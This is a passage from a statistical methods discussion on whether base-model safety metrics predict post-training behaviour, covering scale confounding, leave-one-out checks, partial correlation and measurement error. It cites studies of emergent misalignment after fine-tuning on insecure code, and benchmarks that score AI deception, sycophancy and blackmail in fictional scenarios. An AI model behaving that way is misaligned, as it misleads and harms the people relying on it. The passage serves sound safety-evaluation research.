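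Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation could be driven by DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or could reflect differences between model families. They also suggest that emergent misalignment may appear reliably only above 200 billion parameters. But only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a significant effect with both seeds, and the 671-billion-parameter base version of DeepSeek did not.

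The weaker correlation among the smaller models is poor evidence for a threshold, because their sizes cover a narrower range, which also tends to weaken a correlation. The spread in log size among these nine models is 0.69 times that of the full set of thirteen. If a single straight line described all thirteen, the range formula would give a correlation of about 0.62 among the nine. The observed correlation is lower, at 0.34, but 0.62 is well inside its interval, so nine models are too few to distinguish a gradual increase from a threshold.

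The definition of size also matters. Several of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of their network for each token, but the study counts all their parameters. Counting only the active ones would move the two DeepSeek models from the large end of the scale to near the middle.

In a second experiment, with models fine-tuned on reckless medical advice, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.90 across the twelve open models, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.97. This makes it less likely that the first result was an accident of insecure code or of one set of training runs. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because both experiments used the same twelve models. If the DeepSeek models are unusually fragile for some reason other than size, they would raise both correlations. The paper does not list the medical results for each model, so readers cannot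 repeat the check of leaving out the DeepSeek models.

Schreiber and Goldstein also discuss an earlier study of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Dickson's *The Devil in the Details* (2025), which found a correlation of −0.63 (p = 0.07). These figures imply about nine models and a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 0.06, so the correlation is not significant. Its direction is also uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein take it to mean that larger models are less misaligned, but they also describe the study's scale as inverted relative to theirs, which would ordinarily reverse that interpretation.

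The third study found no clear relationship. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduced EMERGE, a benchmark that tracks eight kinds of misbehavior, including deception and sycophancy. They fine-tuned eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 different datasets. For each behavior, they measured the rise in its rate as a share of the largest possible rise, then averaged across behaviors and datasets. The models' averages have a correlation of −0.15 with log model size (interval −0.77 to 0.62).

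Two of the eight models stand out, possibly for reasons unrelated to alignment. Ministral-3-14B had by far the highest average, 0.565, but it also lost almost seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its bad answers may simply be errors. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, at 0.001, and Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may not have reached enough of its unusual architecture. Without these two models, *r* is 0.04, so the lack of a clear relationship does not depend on them.

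This study excluded mixture-of-experts models, which left no model larger than 70 billion parameters. The spread in log size among its models is 0.55 times that among Schreiber and Goldstein's thirteen. If the trend across those thirteen were real and gradual, the range formula would give a correlation of about 0.53 here. That is below the upper limit of 0.62, so the two studies do not contradict each other statistically.

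The two studies also measured different things. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct is the only model in both. Its average difference was almost exactly zero after training on insecure code, but it was the second most susceptible of the eight models when Domingues and colleagues averaged over their 13 datasets.

The evidence shows only that, in one set of experiments, a few very large models became more misaligned than most smaller ones. It is unclear whether size was the reason, or whether size makes any difference below about 100 billion parameters. Testing more models of the same sizes would help answer the second question, but answering the first requires testing very large models from other developers.

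### What leave-one-out ranges show

A leave-one-out analysis removes each model in turn, recalculates the correlation, and reports the lowest and highest values. It takes almost no effort, and it would have shown that the correlation in the five-model example depended on the fifth model, because removing that model returns *r* to zero. For the data in this section, the leave-one-out ranges are much narrower than the confidence intervals.

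| Data | Models | Correlation | Leave-one-out range | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve-model example (rho) | 12 | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.16 to 0.93 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, all | 13 | 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein, 120 billion or fewer | 9 | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.42 | −0.42 to 0.82 |
| Domingues and colleagues | 8 | −0.15 | −0.34 to −0.06 | −0.77 to 0.62 |

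The range of 0.69 to 0.79 shows whether any single model is responsible for the result. Any two recalculations share at least eleven of the thirteen models, so their results are bound to be similar, and the range does not measure how much the correlation might differ with thirteen other models.

Removing one model at a time can yield a narrow range of correlations even when a pair of models is influential. Removing DeepSeek-V3.1 lowers the correlation only to 0.69, partly because its base version, which is the same size and also has a large difference, keeps the correlation high. Removing both lowers it to 0.61. A dozen models form only 66 pairs, so a researcher can easily check them all. A single model matters more among the nine smaller models, where removing Llama-3.1-70B lowers the correlation from 0.34 to 0.13.

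### Starting scores and the change from them

Schreiber and Goldstein report a second predictor of damage, the model's alignment score before fine-tuning. Models that started out better aligned lost more alignment when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 between the starting score and the change (p = 0.002). This would be important for validating base-model metrics, since it suggests that a good early score is a warning sign.

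The reported p-value, near 0.002, is too small for the number of models. With 12 or 13 models, a correlation of −0.60 has a p-value between 0.03 and 0.04. A p-value near 0.002 requires about 23 observations, and the paper has 23 training runs for the open models (two seeds for each of twelve models, with one run missing). Two other p-values in the same analysis also fit 23 observations. The paper does not give the sample size for this test, but these p-values suggest that it counted each seed as a separate model, which is pseudoreplication. With twelve models, the 95% confidence interval for −0.60 would run from −0.87 to −0.04.

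A more basic problem would remain with any number of models. Call the starting score X and the final score Y. The change is Y − X, so the analysis correlates X with a quantity that contains −X. A model with a high X tends to have a low Y − X for that reason alone. If X and Y have equal spread and a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the starting score and the change is

−√((1 − ρ)/2)

If the starting and final scores are uncorrelated, ρ is zero and the formula gives −0.71. A result of −0.60 corresponds to a ρ of 0.28, so it can arise without any special fragility in well-aligned models, as long as final scores are only weakly related to starting ones. Unequal spreads change these numbers. If fine-tuning leaves every model with the same final score, the correlation is exactly −1, because each extra point in the starting score adds a point to the drop. Schreiber and Goldstein found that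 their −0.60 persisted after they controlled for model size, but X is still on both sides of the correlation after that adjustment.

Their main outcome avoids the problem. Each model has an insecure copy and a secure copy that began from the same score, so subtracting one change from the other cancels it:

(Y_insecure − X) − (Y_secure − X) = Y_insecure − Y_secure

The starting score did not predict this difference (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). In their appendix, Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that well-aligned models may lose more from any fine-tuning, with insecure code adding a roughly constant amount of harm. Even the claim that well-aligned models lose more needs caution, because the loss is again a change from the starting score. Correlating Domingues and colleagues' susceptibility score with the models' original rates of misbehavior would create a similar problem, because those rates are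 part of the score's formula.

For base-model metrics, the simplest safeguard is to correlate the metric with the outcome itself instead of with the improvement. In the twelve-model example, the metric's ranks correlate at 0.71 with the outcome's ranks but at −0.38 with the change in rank. A useless metric would have an average correlation of −0.71 with the change in rank, well past the usual significance threshold of ±0.59 for twelve models, so the −0.38 alone doesn't show that post-training helps the worst models most. If the change is what matters, a permutation test can still give a valid p-value, as long as it shuffles the outcomes among the models and recalculates every change before each new correlation.

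## Model size and training compute as common causes

Differences in scale can produce a correlation that holds across many models, does not depend on any single one, and still carries no information about alignment. Adding more small and large models makes the estimate of that correlation more precise but does not remove the effect of scale.

### How scale links the metric to the outcome

In a causal diagram, an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The simplest diagram for this problem has five variables: scale, capability, disposition, the metric and the outcome. Capability is general skill at tasks such as reading, recall and reasoning. Disposition is any tendency toward good or bad behavior that a model acquires in pretraining and keeps through post-training. Scale has an arrow to capability, which has arrows to the metric and the outcome. A safety metric is supposed to detect disposition,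 so it is useful only if disposition also has arrows to both the metric and the outcome.

Capability would plausibly affect both a base model's safety score and its behavior after post-training. Tice and colleagues' scenarios include a tempting misaligned option, but a weak base model may not understand the scenario well enough for the temptation to affect its choice. It would then choose more or less at random, while a stronger model's choices would depend on what the scenario describes. After post-training, a more capable model may look safer because it follows its system prompt more reliably, or more dangerous because it completes harmful tasks that a weaker model would fail.

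Without any arrows from disposition, the metric and the outcome would still correlate, because capability moves both. If the relationships are straight lines and capability is the only link, then

r(metric, outcome) = r(metric, capability) × r(outcome, capability)

If the metric and the outcome both correlate with capability at 0.8, or both at −0.8, they therefore correlate with each other at 0.64.

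In the twelve-model example, training compute has a rank correlation (rho) of 0.92 with the metric and 0.85 with the outcome. The product of these is 0.78, slightly more than the observed correlation of 0.71 between the metric and the outcome, so scale could account for all of that correlation. Compute also predicts the outcome better than the metric does, and a developer knows the compute before training starts. These results don't prove that the metric misses disposition entirely, because all three correlations come from the same twelve models and are uncertain.

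### Three roles that capability can play

In this diagram, capability is a common cause of the metric and the outcome. Researchers can control for capability by comparing equally capable models directly or by using a partial correlation, which removes the part of each variable that capability predicts. They need to do this to claim that the metric helps choose between models of the same size, but not to claim that it helps rank released models, as long as it ranks them better than size alone does.

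Capability can also be part of how a disposition affects an outcome. Suppose that some base models tend to persist with a task after setbacks, and that a metric measures this tendency. Persistence raises their scores on long reasoning problems and later lets them finish harmful agent tasks that other models abandon. The metric then predicts the outcome because it measures one of the causes, and part of that cause's effect comes through capability. Adjusting for capability would remove that part and make a good metric look weak. A researcher who wants to know how well the metric predicts the outcome should not adjust for capability. Adjustment would make sense only for a narrower question, such as whether persistent models are also more willing to do harm.

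The third role concerns which models are available to test. Developers tend to release only sufficiently capable models, and this selection can create a correlation that is absent from the full set of trained models. In a simple example, half of all training runs use good data and half use poor data, and, independently, half have a large compute budget and half a small one. A run produces a releasable model if it has good data, a large budget or both. This excludes one of the four equally common combinations, and among the remaining three the correlation between data quality and budget is −0.5. A metric that reflects data quality would then correlate with an outcome that depends on budget, although neither affects the other.

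Adjusting for capability makes this problem worse. Among models of exactly equal capability, better data must go with a smaller budget, so the artificial trade-off becomes stricter. Adjusting for budget would remove the false correlation in this example, as would including the unreleased models, which few researchers outside the laboratories can do. If the claim concerns only released models, the correlation is real, but it may change when developers change their release standards.

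Capability can play all three roles at once, and correlations alone don't show which roles it plays. Researchers therefore have to choose what to adjust for based on what they know about how developers trained and selected the models.

### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first broad measurement of how closely safety scores follow capability. The title refers to presenting capability improvements as safety progress. The researchers tested 27 base models and 26 chat models and analyzed the two groups separately.

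They first gave each model a *capability score*, a single number that summarizes its results on 12 general benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. Principal component analysis then found the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, and each model's capability score is its value on that sum. With B for the rescaled results and w for the weights, model i has the score

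K_i = Σ_j w_j B_ij

This first component captured 78.3% of the variance in the benchmark results among base models and 70.8% among chat models. With twelve unrelated benchmarks measured on a very large number of models, each component would capture about 8%. One number per model therefore summarizes the results reasonably well, although it omits more than a fifth of the variance.

Ren and colleagues then calculated Spearman's rho between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer. They did the same with training compute for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. The table shows some of the results for chat models.

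| Benchmark | What it tests | Rho with capability | Rho with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral judgments | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.314 | −0.152 |
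| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.373 | −0.175 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 | −0.911 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability test does. Results for base models were similar, with capability correlations of 0.642 for MT-Bench, 0.697 for TruthfulQA and −0.656 for sycophancy.

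The way a benchmark scores answers can greatly affect how strongly its results correlate with accuracy. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Among chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with only 0.201 for root mean squared calibration error. The Brier score is the squared calibration error plus a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, and this second term accounted for most of the difference in Brier scores between models.

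Ren and colleagues treat positive and negative correlations with capability differently because they are concerned with misleading claims of progress. They conclude that WMDP is not prone to safetywashing, since a developer cannot improve a model's score by making the model more capable. But capability can confound the validation of a metric whether these correlations are positive or negative. If the metric and the outcome both get worse with capability, they correlate positively with each other, just as they would if both improved.

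Sycophancy shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a researcher used sycophancy in base models to predict sycophancy after post-training. The two correlations with capability are −0.656 and −0.668, so if capability were the only link, the base and post-trained scores would still correlate at about 0.44, the product of the two. With 27 models, a rho above about 0.38 is statistically significant, so a study of that size might well report that base-model sycophancy predicts the finished model's sycophancy. The same calculation gives 0.51 for MT-Bench and 0.57 for TruthfulQA. These figures are rough, because the base and chat models are not the same set and rank correlations follow the product rule only approximately, but they are a better baseline for judging a new metric than zero.

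A weak correlation with capability eases only the concern about confounding by scale. Ren and colleagues note that it does not show that a benchmark is good, since one that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.

### What newer models add

The models in *Safetywashing* date from 2024 or earlier. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analyzed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and every pair correlated positively. The 0.79 comes from the 96 model configurations, out of 421, that had results on all 12 benchmarks. These represent 89 distinct models, because the leaderboard lists the same model separately at different levels of reasoning effort. Ilić and Gignac had earlier found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models.

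Developers no longer publish the parameter counts of most frontier models, so Zhu used release date in place of scale. Date accounted for about half of the variance in the general factor behind the scores. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points. Release date also reflects many changes other than scale, such as better data and post-training, so adjusting for it could remove differences that a safety metric should detect.

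In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks on 53 post-trained models from 31 families. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits an earlier result from Ren and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.768 between capability and performance on BBQ questions with enough context to determine the answer. On the ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is "unknown", the correlation was −0.373. A researcher could therefore find strong, weak or negative confounding depending on which BBQ questions they used as the metric.

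*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across 20 models, the headline F1 score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16. On the first nine models, the latter correlation had been 0.85. Even with 20 models, its interval runs from −0.31 to 0.56. A small validation study therefore has trouble estimating the confounding, as well as the correlation that needs to be corrected for it.

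Greater capability can also improve one outcome while worsening another. In the same study, models with higher combined scores on MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) tended to do better at customer-service tasks (correlation 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found a Pearson correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a chatbot rating based on users' votes. Researchers need to measure how capability relates to their own metric and outcome, because they can't infer this from a benchmark's "safety" label or from results on another benchmark.

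### Fifty variants of one size

Holding scale constant rules it out as an explanation. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, produced 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter language model by varying the training objective, learning rate and data. They fine-tuned every variant on the same tasks and tested which measurements taken before fine-tuning predicted the results. These results were about capabilities, so the study tests the general method of prediction but provides no evidence about any safety metric.

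The most familiar early measurement is *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to the actual next tokens of a text. Across models of different sizes, lower perplexity generally goes with better performance after fine-tuning. Zeng and colleagues tested whether this holds at a fixed size. They formed all 1,225 pairs of variants and counted how often perplexity picked the variant that did better after fine-tuning, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They ran the same test on a version of perplexity based on filling in masked stretches of text, and on few-shot scores, which measure performance when the prompt contains one to five solved examples.

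| Measurement before fine-tuning | Common sense (%) | Questions with retrieved documents (%) | Questions from memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Masked-text perplexity | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot, common sense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot, retrieved documents | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot, memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |

Ordinary perplexity did worse than chance on all three outcomes, so a developer who used it to choose between two variants would usually have picked the wrong one. Only one of the three few-shot scores was clearly useful, with 70% to 77% accuracy. The few-shot score for answering from memory was below chance even at predicting performance on the same task after fine-tuning. A classifier that combined all five measurements reached 73% to 75% accuracy on variants left out of its training. It was close to chance on the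 20% of pairs with the most similar outcomes and right about 90% of the time on the 20% with the largest differences.

An obvious explanation for perplexity's failure is that the variants had different training objectives. Some learned to predict the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures. Others learned to fill in masked stretches of text, which makes them worse at next-token prediction but seems to help with fine-tuning. The five variants trained only on masked text had worse average perplexity than the five trained only on next-token prediction, but they averaged about 74 on common sense after fine-tuning, compared with about 71. The objective is therefore a common cause that improves one measure while worsening the other.

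The model-by-model results in the paper's appendix can be used to check whether this is the whole explanation. They include seven groups of five variants that differ only in learning rate within each group. Excluding ties after rounding, there are 64 pairs within the groups, and perplexity predicts the better commonsense score in only 8 of them, so it does even worse when the objective is fixed. Higher learning rates usually worsened perplexity but improved the fine-tuned score, which makes the learning rate another common cause.

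The appendix also has two sets of six variants that differ only in their data mixture, which is closer to the choice a developer faces when looking for safer pretraining data. The variant with lower perplexity has the better commonsense score in 10 of the 28 untied pairs. This may be partly because Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity on the Pile, a public collection of varied text, which would favor mixtures that resemble it.

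The learning rate also casts doubt on the best few-shot score. Twelve variants trained at the two highest learning rates scored above 42 on the few-shot test with retrieved documents, and no other variant scored above 39.1. These twelve also tended to do well on common sense after fine-tuning. The few-shot score correctly ranks about 94% of the pairs that match one of the twelve with one of the other 38 variants, but only about 55% of the remaining pairs. Most of its success on common sense therefore comes from separating two groups that differ in learning rate. The gap between the groups' few-shot scores may be partly an artifact of the evaluation, since the appendix prints the scores for the highest learning rates with an extra decimal place, which suggests a separate run.

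According to the main text, Zeng and colleagues made the variants by training one existing model on another 100 billion tokens, although an appendix describes pretraining 50 models. If the main text is right, all 50 variants share an ancestor. A low learning rate would leave the ancestor's perplexity nearly intact, while a high one would change the model more. This pattern might not appear in models trained from scratch, so the results may not generalize to them. The 1,225 pairs are also not independent, because each variant appears in 49 of them.

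The study gives good evidence that a measurement can predict well across model sizes but badly among models of the same size. It gives weaker evidence that perplexity is generally misleading at a fixed size, since perplexity's failure here depended on which training choices the team varied. Other common causes remain even when size is held constant.

### Pairs within and between size tiers

The twelve-model example has the same weakness, and we can show it by counting pairs instead of running a regression. Of the 66 pairs, 48 have models from different size tiers and 18 have models from the same tier.

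| Pairs | Number | Ordered correctly by the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Different tiers | 48 | 43 |
| Both small | 6 | 0 |
| Both medium | 6 | 2 |
| Both large | 6 | 4 |

The metric is right for 90% of pairs from different tiers and 33% of pairs within a tier. The overall figure of 74% is high mainly because most pairs come from different tiers. Guessing that the model from the larger tier will be worse gives the right answer for 46 of the 48 cross-tier pairs, three more than the metric.

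The 74% therefore does not help a developer choose between two models of equal size. The 33% is a poor guide too, because a metric that was useless within tiers would order 6 or fewer of the 18 pairs correctly about 17% of the time. That leaves little reason to believe that the metric is systematically wrong, but the within-tier results also show no sign of the usefulness that the rho of 0.71 suggested. The increase from 0 correct pairs among the small models to 4 among the large ones could easily be chance, since each tier contains only four models.

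This comparison works best when the sizes form clear groups, as they do here. The sizes of public models are often spread more evenly, so a researcher has to decide how close in size two models must be to count as a match. That decision also depends on how the researcher defines size.

### Parameters, compute and capability as different controls

Parameter count is easy to find for open models, but it ignores how long the developer trained them. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the two:

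C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Two models with 7 billion parameters differ fourfold in compute if one was trained on four times as many tokens. Matching them only on parameter count would still let that difference affect both the metric and the outcome.

Compute in turn ignores how well a developer used it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models from 21 families and extracted capability scores from standard benchmarks, much as Ren and colleagues did. Within a family, capability rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute, which accounted for more than 90% of the variance. The lines differed between families. For a model m in family f, with capability S,

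S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

The slope θ_f is how much capability the family gains from additional compute, and ν_f is its starting level. Both reflect the family's data and training recipe.

Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds two points of capability in each of two model families, and family A is one point ahead of family B at every level of compute. Family B then needs √10, or about 3.2, times as much compute to match a model from family A. Ruan and colleagues use this kind of conversion to express any model's capability as the compute that a reference family, Llama 2, would have needed to reach it. If a validation study matched models from the two families on actual compute, family A's models would still be one point more capable, so capability could still produce a correlation between the metric and the outcome.

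Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would do on tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Capability scores gave much more accurate predictions than training compute did. In *Safetywashing*, the chat version of Llama-3 8B has a capability score of 1.10, while Falcon 40B, with five times as many parameters, has 0.54. A researcher who controlled for parameter count would treat the less capable model as the larger one.

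Compute and capability still had a rank correlation of 0.965 across the base models in *Safetywashing*. This is compatible with differences in efficiency between families, because those differences are small compared with the gap between the weakest and strongest models in such a broad set. Controlling for either compute or capability would therefore give similar results there. Among models with similar compute, efficiency accounts for more of the variation in capability, so the choice of control matters most in the comparisons that a developer with a fixed budget needs to make.

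Capability is the better control if scale affects the metric and the outcome only through capability. But scale may also affect them in other ways. For instance, a larger model might memorize more of what its training text says about AI, which could affect both variables without changing its benchmark scores. Controlling for compute would capture this effect, which a capability score would miss. Another advantage of compute is that developers usually set the budget before training, so a model's disposition cannot affect it. Capability, however, is a product of training and may be a step on the path from disposition to outcome. Reporting the result with each control separately shows whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

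A capability score can also contain part of the metric under test. Ruan and colleagues include TruthfulQA among their capability benchmarks, while Ren and colleagues test it as a safety benchmark. Adjusting a truthfulness metric for a capability score that includes TruthfulQA would remove some of what the metric is meant to measure. The score should come from benchmarks that share no questions or subject matter with the metric or the outcome.

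## Adjusting for scale with partial correlation

Few researchers can train fifty model variants of the same size, as Zeng and colleagues did. A typical validation study has a dozen public models of very different sizes, and the researcher has to estimate how the metric and the outcome would correlate among models of equal scale. The usual tool is partial correlation, which removes from each variable the part that scale predicts and then correlates what remains.

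### The formula and the residuals

Write r_mo for the correlation between metric and outcome, r_ms for metric and scale, and r_os for outcome and scale. The partial correlation is

r_mo·s = (r_mo − r_ms × r_os) / √[(1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_os²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that scale alone would produce, so subtracting it leaves the part that scale doesn't explain. The denominator rescales this remainder because both variables vary less once the effect of scale is removed.

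An equivalent way to compute the partial rank correlation is easier to picture. The researcher ranks the models by metric, outcome and scale, then fits two straight lines that predict the metric rank and the outcome rank from the scale rank. Each model then has two residuals, its actual ranks minus its predicted ones. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of residuals is the partial rank correlation.

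In the twelve-model example, C small is third in compute. The lines predict a metric rank of 3.3 and an outcome rank of 3.5, but its actual ranks are 5 and 1. It therefore looks worse on the metric, and behaves better after post-training, than expected for its compute.

| Model | Metric residual | Outcome residual |
|---|---|---|
| A small | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| B small | −1.4 | 1.3 |
| C small | 1.7 | −2.5 |
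| D small | −1.2 | −2.4 |
| A medium | −1.1 | 1.8 |
| B medium | 2.0 | −1.1 |
| C medium | −1.0 | 3.1 |
| D medium | 1.1 | −1.8 |
| A large | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| B large | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| C large | 1.4 | −1.3 |
| D large | −1.5 | −0.2 |

The two residuals have the same sign for five models and opposite signs for seven. With the correlations from the previous section, the formula gives a partial correlation of (0.713 − 0.916 × 0.846)/0.214 = −0.29.

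Fisher's transformation gives an interval for a partial correlation too, but each control costs as much precision as losing one model. With k controls, the variance of z for a rank correlation is

(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3 − k)

Here z is −0.298 and its standard error is 0.361, so the 95% interval runs from −0.76 to 0.39. (It treats the twelve models as independent, although they come from four families.)

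Scale accounts for the raw correlation of 0.71. No positive correlation remains after adjusting for scale, so the raw correlation is not good evidence for the metric.

The metric may still be useful at a fixed scale. The interval includes a partial correlation of 0.3, at which the metric would correctly order roughly 60% of pairs of equally large models. The interval also includes strongly negative values, so the estimate's minus sign is weak evidence about the direction of the relationship. Controlling for the three size tiers instead of compute, by subtracting each tier's average rank from the ranks of its four models, gives −0.23 with an interval from −0.75 to 0.48. This is consistent with the within-tier comparisons, where the metric ordered 6 of 18 pairs correctly.

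### How many models an adjusted test needs

Suppose the true partial correlation is 0.5, which would make the metric quite useful. The table shows the chance that a study of twelve models finds a significant result and the number of models needed for an 80% chance. It uses the simpler variance 1/(n − 3 − k), which leaves out the correction for ranks.

| Controls | Chance of significance with 12 models | Models needed for an 80% chance |
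|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 29 |
| 1 | 34% | 30 |
| 2 | 31% | 31 |
| 4 | 23% | 33 |

With the correction for ranks, a study of twelve models with one control has 31% power, so it would miss a good metric about two times in three. The number of models needed becomes about 33.

Controlling for scale makes a study harder mainly because the correlation at a fixed scale is often much weaker than the raw one, and weak correlations need far more data to detect. For a true partial correlation of 0.3, the study would need about 86 models. A single control also uses up a degree of freedom, but this lowers the chance of success only from 38% to 34%, a small effect compared with that of having too few models. Ruan and colleagues assembled 77 base models from public sources, so computing the metric on thirty is feasible. Measuring the outcome is harder, because somebody has to put all thirty through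 the same post-training.

### Errors in the measure of scale

The formula removes only the part of each variable that *measured* scale predicts. If the measurement contains errors, some of the true effect of scale remains in both sets of residuals and makes them correlate.

A simple case shows how much can stay behind. Let the metric and the outcome each correlate at 0.9 with true scale and have no other connection, so that the raw correlation is 0.81 and the correct partial correlation is zero. Let λ be the reliability of the scale measure, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true scale. The partial correlation is then

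0.81(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.81λ)

| Reliability of the scale measure | Partial correlation left over | Chance of a false positive, 12 models | Chance of a false positive, 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 8% | 41% |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.80 | 0.46 | 29% | over 99% |

More data makes the problem worse. The leftover correlation is usually not statistically significant in a study of twelve models, but a study of a hundred estimates it precisely enough to make it significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, describe the same pattern in social science, where researchers often claim that a new questionnaire predicts something beyond what existing ones predict. In their simulations and analysis, the false positive rate was highest with large samples and moderately reliable measures,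 and in some cases approached 100%.

For language models, the control variable can contain error even when the parameter count is correct. If capability is the real common cause, a researcher who controls for compute is using an imperfect measure of it. Compute and capability had a rank correlation of 0.965 across the base models that Ren and colleagues studied. Squaring this gives a reliability of about 0.93, which in the case above leaves a partial correlation of 0.23 for a metric that measures only capability.

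Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error together with the relationships between variables. A dozen base models are too few to fit a structural equation model with any confidence, but a researcher can still recalculate the partial correlation under several assumed reliabilities and report how much it changes.

### Noise in the metric and the outcome

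Errors in the other two variables have the opposite effect. If the errors are independent of each other and of everything else, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the outcome)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, a true correlation of 0.7 between them appears as about 0.48. A researcher can estimate these reliabilities by splitting the questions in half and comparing the models' scores on the two halves, or by post-training the same base models again with new seeds.

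Adjustment makes this shrinkage much worse, because it takes away real differences between models and leaves the noise. Suppose that the metric in the twelve-model example has a reliability of 0.9, so that 10% of its variance is noise. Compute accounts for 84% of the variance in the metric's ranks, which leaves 16%. Ten of those sixteen points are noise, so the reliability of the residuals is only 0.38. In general it is

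(reliability − r²) / (1 − r²)

where r is the variable's correlation with scale. An outcome with the same reliability of 0.9 keeps a reliability of 0.65 after adjustment. The square root of 0.38 × 0.65 is about 0.5, so a true partial correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.25. Twelve models would have about an 11% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would take more than 120 models.

Reducing measurement noise therefore helps an adjusted analysis more than a raw one. If noise fell from 10% of the variance to 2% in both variables, the raw correlation would hardly change, but the true partial correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.45 instead of 0.25. Adding questions and repeating post-training runs can reduce the noise this much.

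### Curved effects of scale

Both regressions fit straight lines. If the true effect of scale is curved, some of it stays in the residuals, where it acts like an error in the measure of scale.

Failing to take the logarithm of a control variable is usually a problem with parameter count and compute, because they span several orders of magnitude. Suppose compute rises tenfold at each step across five models, and a metric and an outcome each correlate at 0.9 with the logarithm of compute but are otherwise unrelated. Controlling for the logarithm gives a partial correlation of zero between the metric and the outcome. Controlling for plain compute gives 0.64, because plain compute correlates at only 0.76 with its logarithm in this example. Using ranks avoids this problem, since plain compute and its logarithm put the models in the same order.

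Using ranks does not help when the effect of scale changes direction. The rate of misaligned choices could fall from small to medium models as comprehension of the questions improves, then rise again in large models that can recognize what makes the misaligned option tempting. If the metric and the outcome both follow this U-shape, a straight line fitted to the ranks is nearly flat, so the adjustment removes almost none of the effect of scale.

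*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo et al., 2024) shows how adjustment can change a conclusion, and probably also how a curved relationship can remain after adjustment. The paper tests a theory about the *generalization gap*, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. The theory predicts a larger gap when the path of the network's weights during training has a higher fractal dimension, which is roughly a measure of how densely the path fills the space around it. Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues trained networks on image and tabular data with every combination of six learning rates and six batch sizes, using ten random seeds per combination on the smaller tasks.

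The raw correlations mostly supported the theory. For five-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits, Spearman's rho between the ordinary version of the dimension and the gap was 0.67. But the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which the researcher sets before training, had a correlation of −0.95 with the gap. When Tan and colleagues controlled for learning rate within each batch size, the partial correlation was 0.63 at the smallest batch size. At the other five, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.22 and was never significant.

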